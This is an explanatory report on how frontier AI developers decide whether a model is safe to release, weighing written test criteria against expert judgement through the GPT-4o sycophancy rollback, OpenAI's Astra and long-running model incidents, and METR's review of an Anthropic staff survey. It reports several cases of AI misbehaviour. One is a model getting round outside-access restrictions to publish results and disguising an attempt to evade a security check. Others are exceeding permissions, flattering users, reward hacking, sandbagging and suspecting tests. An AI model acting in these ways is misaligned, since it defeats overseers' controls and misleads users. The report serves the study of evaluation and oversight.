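# When specified safety tests and expert judgement disagree about whether a frontier AI model is safe

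## Two ways to decide that an AI model is safe enough

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance one year behind the state of the art. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, bring out new models every few months and have to decide whether each one is safe enough to release. The main concern is that a model might cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems, or by acting against the people who run it.

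Most of the rules for this decision began as company policies. Anthropic published the first set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union then built on these frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices correspond to the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

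### How a company reaches the decision

The evidence starts with tests, called evaluations. Some measure how well the model does tasks that resemble a dangerous activity. Others test the safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors, access limits and security measures that reduce the risk from the model. Outside organisations do some of this testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), an industry association's account of its members' practice, treats outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal process, not a replacement for it.

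A test score means little until someone decides how much ability is too much. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at High. A model at Critical needs them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

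Testing often aims to show that a model is clearly below a threshold, a finding called a rule-out. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to new test results "in addition to expert assessments". Although OpenAI had not concluded that Astra met the threshold, it tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the stricter requirements, and kept testing. By 1 September it had more evidence and had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names it as the company's first model to do so.

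At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends approval, further testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An override occurs when someone with that kind of authority decides against what the criteria or the reviewers indicate.

Whether a model is safe enough to release can depend on who will use it and which safeguards it has. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic explained the arrangement in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests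 and the release decision.

### Checking against criteria and judging the whole

Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough involves two activities. The first, checklist verification, means checking whether a model, developer or product meets criteria specified in advance. For example, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from all its models, every three to six months. Anyone can check the publication dates without needing an opinion about AI. A rule against releasing any model that solves more than a fixed share of the tasks in a hacking test would work the same way.

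Open-ended judgement is an expert's overall view of the risk, drawing on any evidence and including hazards that no criterion covers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low. Anthropic said it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. It would be hard to write a criterion in advance for this kind of uncertainty.

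The field's vocabulary has a similar split. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test or measurement and "assessment" for a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a conclusion. That evidence may include interviews and documents as well as scores. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training.

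Most real assessments combine specified tests with expert judgement. The Astra decision rested on both scores and expert views. OpenAI's condition for releasing a model at High is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and only an expert can say what is sufficient. Some tests also include expert opinion. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams worked on a problem with the model's help and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, agreed with Anthropic that these results did not cross a threshold, but asked what higher number would have. Mowshowitz describes the general method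 as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe", and says it produces good decisions most of the time.

Even so, it helps to keep the two apart on paper, because they can give different answers. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Experts satisfied | Experts not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria met** | Agreement: safe enough | Disagreement: passed but doubted |
| **Criteria not met** | Disagreement: failed but trusted | Agreement: not safe enough |

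In a "passed but doubted" case, following the criteria risks releasing a model that causes harm someone foresaw. In a "failed but trusted" case, following the experts risks making the criteria worthless, since a company under commercial pressure can usually find someone who thinks the product is fine. A failed rule-out doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, because the tests have shown neither that the model is below the threshold nor that it has reached it. Someone then has to decide how to treat the model, and OpenAI treated Astra as though it might have reached the threshold.

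### Why they disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is a hazard that no criterion covers. Criteria list the dangers their writers had in mind, and a tester may notice something else. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o scored well but made some testers uneasy. A framework can also cover the right danger at the wrong stage. OpenAI's High threshold ties its safeguards to deployment, but in the summer of 2026 an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose during OpenAI's internal testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Developers can also remove criteria. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's 2026 revision of its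 policy removed the references to cyber operations without explanation.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer registers gains in ability. Suppose one model solves 48 of a test's 50 hacking tasks and its successor solves all 50. The successor may be slightly better or many times better, and the scores don't show which. While models still failed the test, it could help rule out dangerous abilities, since a model that cannot do easy tasks will not manage hard ones. Once models pass, the test can no longer do this, but a perfect score does not prove danger either if the real activity is much harder than the test, so experts have to estimate how much harder it is.

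Some test results are also invalid because the score does not measure the ability in question. OpenAI lists several ways this happens. A score is too high if the model exploits a loophole in the task (reward hacking) or has already seen the answers (contamination). It is too low if the model refuses the task, does badly on purpose (sandbagging), or cannot complete the task because a file is missing. The error can be large. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them.

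Test scores also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A low score under a small token limit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Experts may also have reason to doubt a passing result. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately underperform. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the comparison samples. That suspicion is a reason to trust the score less.

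A criterion may also be set at the wrong level or poorly worded. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the High threshold for cybersecurity was vague and depended on a model "automating" attacks, when AI might hugely strengthen human attackers well before it automated anything. The same post called the Critical threshold extremely high. The consequences attached to a threshold can also affect whether a company declares it reached. Anthropic came to argue that its old policy gave it a reason not to do so, because that would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. People can also read the same threshold differently. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered one of its autonomy thresholds, and cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9.

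These are all faults in the criteria or the tests, but experts can also be wrong, because they may be biased, under pressure or poorly informed. Brundage and colleagues describe groupthink in close-knit teams, where people keep their doubts to themselves, and commercial pressure on safety staff to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outside experts may be biased too. Many AI experts own shares in AI companies, and an auditor paid by the client may expect less work after an unfavourable finding. Outsiders may also see too little of the system to judge it. OpenAI has begun to bring reviewers from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the resolution of disputes. Such rules deal with bias and access more readily than with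 groupthink, which can arise without a financial stake.

### Safety cases

One way to consider specified tests and expert judgement together is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other safety-critical industries adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

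The rule-out is the simplest example. The objective is that the model should not cause catastrophic harm, the argument is that it lacks the ability, and the evidence is a set of tests that it failed. A reviewer can verify much of this with a checklist that covers whether the testers ran the tests, what the scores were, and whether the version they tested is the one being released. But the case also depends on a judgement that a model that fails those tests would be unable to cause catastrophic harm in the real world. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, suggest a procedure for challenging such judgements. The writer sends the case to a red team, a group whose task is to attack it. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back.

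Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example of this type of argument. Its section on misalignment makes numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The section gives evidence under each claim, followed by a list of limitations, but nobody can simply mark a claim that something is "unlikely" as met or unmet.

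Researchers disagree about how much a safety case adds. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that AI safety cases rely mostly on testers having found nothing wrong with a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one step. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality that approves a decision somebody has already made. They resist turning safety cases into fixed standards because each argument should fit the particular system. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". For now, a safety case is better at showing where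 a decision depends on judgement than at replacing that judgement.

When checking and judgement do conflict, the same five questions apply to an AI model, an aircraft, a reactor or a drug:

- Did it meet the written criteria, or did the criteria give no clear answer?
- What did the experts think, and what had they seen?
- Which of the two governed the decision, and who had the authority to choose?
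- What did anyone write down? The fullest form is a dissent record, a document that preserves the disagreement, the reasons on each side and how it was resolved.
- What happened next? This needs some care, because a reckless release can turn out harmless by luck, and a product that someone held back never shows what it would have done.

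## GPT-4o, April 2025: good test results and uneasy testers

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched it the previous May and updated it several times since, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

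Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts differ on one important point: what the testers had noticed before the launch.

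### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's engineers had prepared many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these out on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

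OpenAI rolled out HH to everyone over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of more worrying replies, in which ChatGPT praised a user who had stopped taking medication and insisted to another that they were a divine messenger.

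OpenAI watched the early usage over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This was quick but could only reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

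The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Nobody can attribute these cases to HH, which was on general release for only about four days, and such reports rarely show how much the chatbot contributed.

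### What could have stopped the launch

OpenAI put its updates through four kinds of check. In the post-mortem it describes only the safety tests as able to block a launch.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Formal power to block? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No | Generally good |
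| Hands-on expert checks | How the model feels to someone who spends a long time using it | No | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | Among the highest-scoring versions |
| Small user trials | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | No | Users liked it |

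OpenAI's safety tests for its most advanced models also covered severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and included red teaming by people inside and outside the company. OpenAI had some tests for deception and hallucination, where a model presents false statements as fact, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

The hands-on testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI called their work "vibe checks" and relied on it to catch problems that automated tests or user trials might miss. Their doubts alone could not stop a launch, so someone had to decide what to do about them.

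### How user ratings produced flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring process rates them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update's other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

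An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Two changes that each took 10 percentage points from the main signal would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would make the flattering reply score higher.

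The user trials were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned in training to win approval will look better in a trial that measures approval.

### How much a vague warning should weigh

No test measured sycophancy, although it was already against the Model Spec. The update scored well and trial users liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts alone, but decided to launch because of the positive response from users.

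OpenAI says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not name it as the fault. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and gave users exaggerated approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also cite three employees who said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

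Both accounts could be true if staff talked about sycophancy informally and nobody recorded it as a finding from the hands-on checks. OpenAI has not published a record of dissent that would settle the question. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem only that "we" decided to launch. Georgetown Law lists who authorised the release among the questions still open in July 2025.

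The difference between the accounts matters because a specific warning is much easier to act on. If the testers had reported sycophancy, OpenAI could have measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and public sets of test questions were available. Adler, who had previously led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI should have had such a test, but asked what it would have shown.

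If the testers said only that the model felt slightly off, the value of their warning depends on how often they say this about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI has not published that figure. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates. If they also feel uneasy about 20% of the sound ones, an update that makes them uneasy has about a 17% chance of having a serious fault, up from 5% for updates in general. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the sound ones, the chance is about 46%.

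Even 17% seems a good reason to spend a few more days on a product with 500 million weekly users, though probably not to abandon the update. The testers could have used the time to collect examples of what bothered them and compare these with the Model Spec, which might have made their vague warning more specific.

The good results were also weaker evidence against the testers' doubts than they looked. A high maths score doesn't address a doubt about the model's manner. The hands-on checks were meant to find what the other checks missed, so it made little sense to set them aside because the other checks had found nothing. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, thought that setting them aside was the company's biggest mistake. OpenAI itself called the launch "the wrong call" and said that the testers had picked up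 on a blind spot in its metrics.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, hallucination, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good. Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on checks, invite some users to try new versions early and explain the known limitations of each update.

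OpenAI did add the sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives the latest GPT-4o a score of 0.145, where lower is better. The GPT-5 model that succeeded it scored 0.052, and a version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. These low test scores are not very surprising, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. Measurements from real conversations are better evidence. In figures OpenAI called preliminary, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

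GPT-5's pre-launch testing had a different gap. In the May post-mortem, OpenAI had said it was researching emotional reliance on the chatbot but did not yet test for it before a launch. It still had no such test ready when it launched GPT-5 in August. By October it had built one, along with a test of conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and it ran both on the August model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model's responses stayed within policy 50.7% of the time on emotional reliance and 27.3% of the time on mental health. A version released on 3 October scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

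OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the low scores do not represent ordinary use. Still, it had launched a model with a serious weakness that none of its tests could detect. It had apologised for doing the same thing three months earlier, and the weakness was in an area it had already identified.

The promise to block launches on qualitative signals is harder to check. OpenAI is not publicly known to have held back a launch on testers' impressions alone. This is weak evidence that it has never done so, because a company has little reason to announce such a delay. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

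The nearest public sign of a change came in September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. This formal check on behaviour can stop a model, but it is unclear whether a tester's unease alone could cause a model to fail.

The commercial pressure that favoured the April launch continued. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

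### A long-running model, July 2026

OpenAI later found another gap in its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed only its own staff to use the model, with limits and monitoring, and found that it did things the existing tests had not captured.

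Earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The task came from a public competition whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised the attempt so that a security check would not detect it. Each step in such a sequence could look acceptable even when the outcome was not, and many safety controls check only one step at a time.

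OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention since.

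The replay is fairly weak evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI gave no figures for it, and tested the safeguards on the kind of failure it had designed them to catch. The low severity rating was also a matter of judgement. In one of the missed cases, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees.

The next day, the company disclosed the more serious incident involving Hugging Face, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. In August it went beyond restricting a model's use and paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and kept its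 largest planned training run on hold while it gathered such evidence.

In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI responded to unexpected model behaviour by writing a test for it, which is a good way to check whether a known fault has gone. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and that Astra did so in none. Such a test cannot reveal a fault that nobody has seen yet, and OpenAI acknowledged in July that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

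The main difference between the two responses is how many people were using the model when OpenAI found the problem. In 2026 only a limited group of staff were using it, so OpenAI could pause access without withdrawing a product. OpenAI also ran limited user trials in 2025, but those measured whether people liked the model, and a limited trial helps only if someone is looking for the right kind of fault.

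Even limited use carries some risk. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The submission was only a better way to train a small language model, but if the model had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

The 2026 pause is also a weak test of the promise to act on qualitative signals. Staff had records of a model breaking explicit restrictions, which are far easier to act on than a feeling that something is slightly off. OpenAI probably also gave up less by pausing an internal model than it would have by delaying an update that users liked. The promise would matter most when a popular model has good scores but a few testers are uneasy, as in April 2025.

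## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol: judgement where the tests gave no answer

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o gave a clear result, which a few testers doubted. But for two models in 2026, the tests for a dangerous ability no longer gave a usable result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the tests of whether it could automate AI research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR concluded that neither model could automate AI research, but in both cases it had to rely on evidence beyond those results.

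### Why Anthropic turned to its staff

Anthropic worries that a model able to do most of the work of research could speed up technical progress very suddenly. Its February 2026 Risk Report gives the example of an authoritarian government that turns a lead in AI into a lead in weapons and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could also exploit the technology they were developing, and AI that improves AI could bring many other risks at once. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low because it judged that the model was neither able nor very close to being able to do all the work of research itself.

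To support that claim, Anthropic compared the model with an entry-level researcher or engineer at the company, a grade it calls L4. If Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its most junior researchers, it couldn't replace the whole research staff. For earlier models, tests had made this fairly easy to show. By February 2026 they gave much weaker support:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
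| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on scaled-down Anthropic research projects | Scored 0.613, above the rule-out threshold of 0.6 |
| Tracking how fast Anthropic's models improve | Roughly steady progress, with low confidence |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic |

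Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6 that the tests' designer had set by judgement. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the test to show that the model fell short of a junior researcher.

The survey was the remaining evidence. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

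Five of the 16 participants first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then put the chance below 50%, but the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic's report still said that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

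### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue is serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion, and METR found none.

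METR graded the answer options as a significant issue. Someone who put the chance that the model met the threshold at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

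METR objected that Anthropic had counted a non-response as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

METR treated the follow-up messages themselves as a minor issue. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR also noted that Anthropic had contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk. This seems the more serious fault, because anyone who misread the question and ticked "unlikely" would have had no chance to correct it, so the follow-ups could make the result more reassuring but not less.

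The survey's wording may have pushed people the same way. It opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR graded this as minor, along with Anthropic leaving the word "modest" out of its published description of the improvements. That made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was, since a model might fail to replace a researcher after modest improvements but manage it after large ones.

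The small sample was another minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample from a large staff, and all of them had freely answered no, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still have thought the answer was yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Anthropic chose its sample deliberately, to include people in infrastructure and maintenance as well as research.

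Another significant objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, assuming that models would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models' performance with experts' in each field.

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. Models might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Such a model could be dangerous in the way Anthropic feared and still fail the comparison with a junior researcher because it could not set its own priorities. METR therefore said it was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

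### How well people judge their own use of AI

METR's remaining significant objection was that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Its main evidence was a randomised controlled trial of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects with early-2025 AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet they thought it made them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds a result that may help explain the mistake. An AI agent attempted a small set of the same tasks, and its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Developers who see working code appear quickly may not notice how much time they spend fixing it.

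The 19% figure is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

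The trial is still relevant to the survey because it shows that people's judgements of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underestimated Opus 4.6. The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and if Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too ready to say that the model could replace a colleague, which would make their "no" more reassuring. The staff's estimates of their own productivity also suggest that such judgements are unreliable. They implied that the model made one person 1.3 times as productive and another eight times, although some of that gap may reflect different kinds of work.

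METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools. Staff based their reports partly on using earlier versions of Opus 4.6. Later experiments on expert accuracy are relevant to deciding when to trust such judgements.

### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report. It was persuaded by other evidence, mainly its own tests of the model and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research.

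Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the survey the model seems to have a 20% chance of being able to automate research. If it can't, there is a 90% chance that everyone ends up saying "unlikely". If it can, there is still a 60% chance of that result, because the answers are so coarse and the follow-ups are one-sided. A unanimous "unlikely" then lowers the chance that the model can automate research from 20% to about 14%.

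Suppose months of public use pass without a report of automated research. Say the chance of this is 95% if the model lacks the ability and 5% if the model has it. The estimated chance that the model has the ability then drops from 14% to about 0.9%. Without the survey it would have dropped to 1.3%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from public use.

Anthropic also gave METR some unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence. It had reached a similar view in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR agreed then that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks.

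Evidence from public use arrives only after a release, so a company can't use it when deciding whether to release a model. METR's agreement in May therefore does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February. The absence of reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about most other fields, because the companies best placed to automate AI research are the ones that build the models, and they might keep such an advance to themselves.

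### How METR recorded the disagreement

METR's review comes close to a full dissent record. It gives the reasons for each disagreement and its severity, and recommends changes, including a larger sample and more neutral wording. METR began the work on 6 March, after the model's release, and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the review. The original covered Anthropic's report as it stood and listed five significant issues and four minor ones. The updated version allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make about the missing answer and the word "modest", and listed four significant issues and three minor ones.

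METR sensibly published both versions and recommended the original to readers. If it had published only the updated review, readers would have had to work through the appendix to learn that Anthropic had misreported the survey.

The weak point was Anthropic's control over publication. Its nondisclosure agreement with METR allowed it to remove sensitive information from the review, although it removed nothing, and to veto publication altogether. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least have noticed if it was never published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. METR does this work without payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

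By November 2026, new terms gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information and gave METR the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but outsiders could check less of the reasoning than in the spring.

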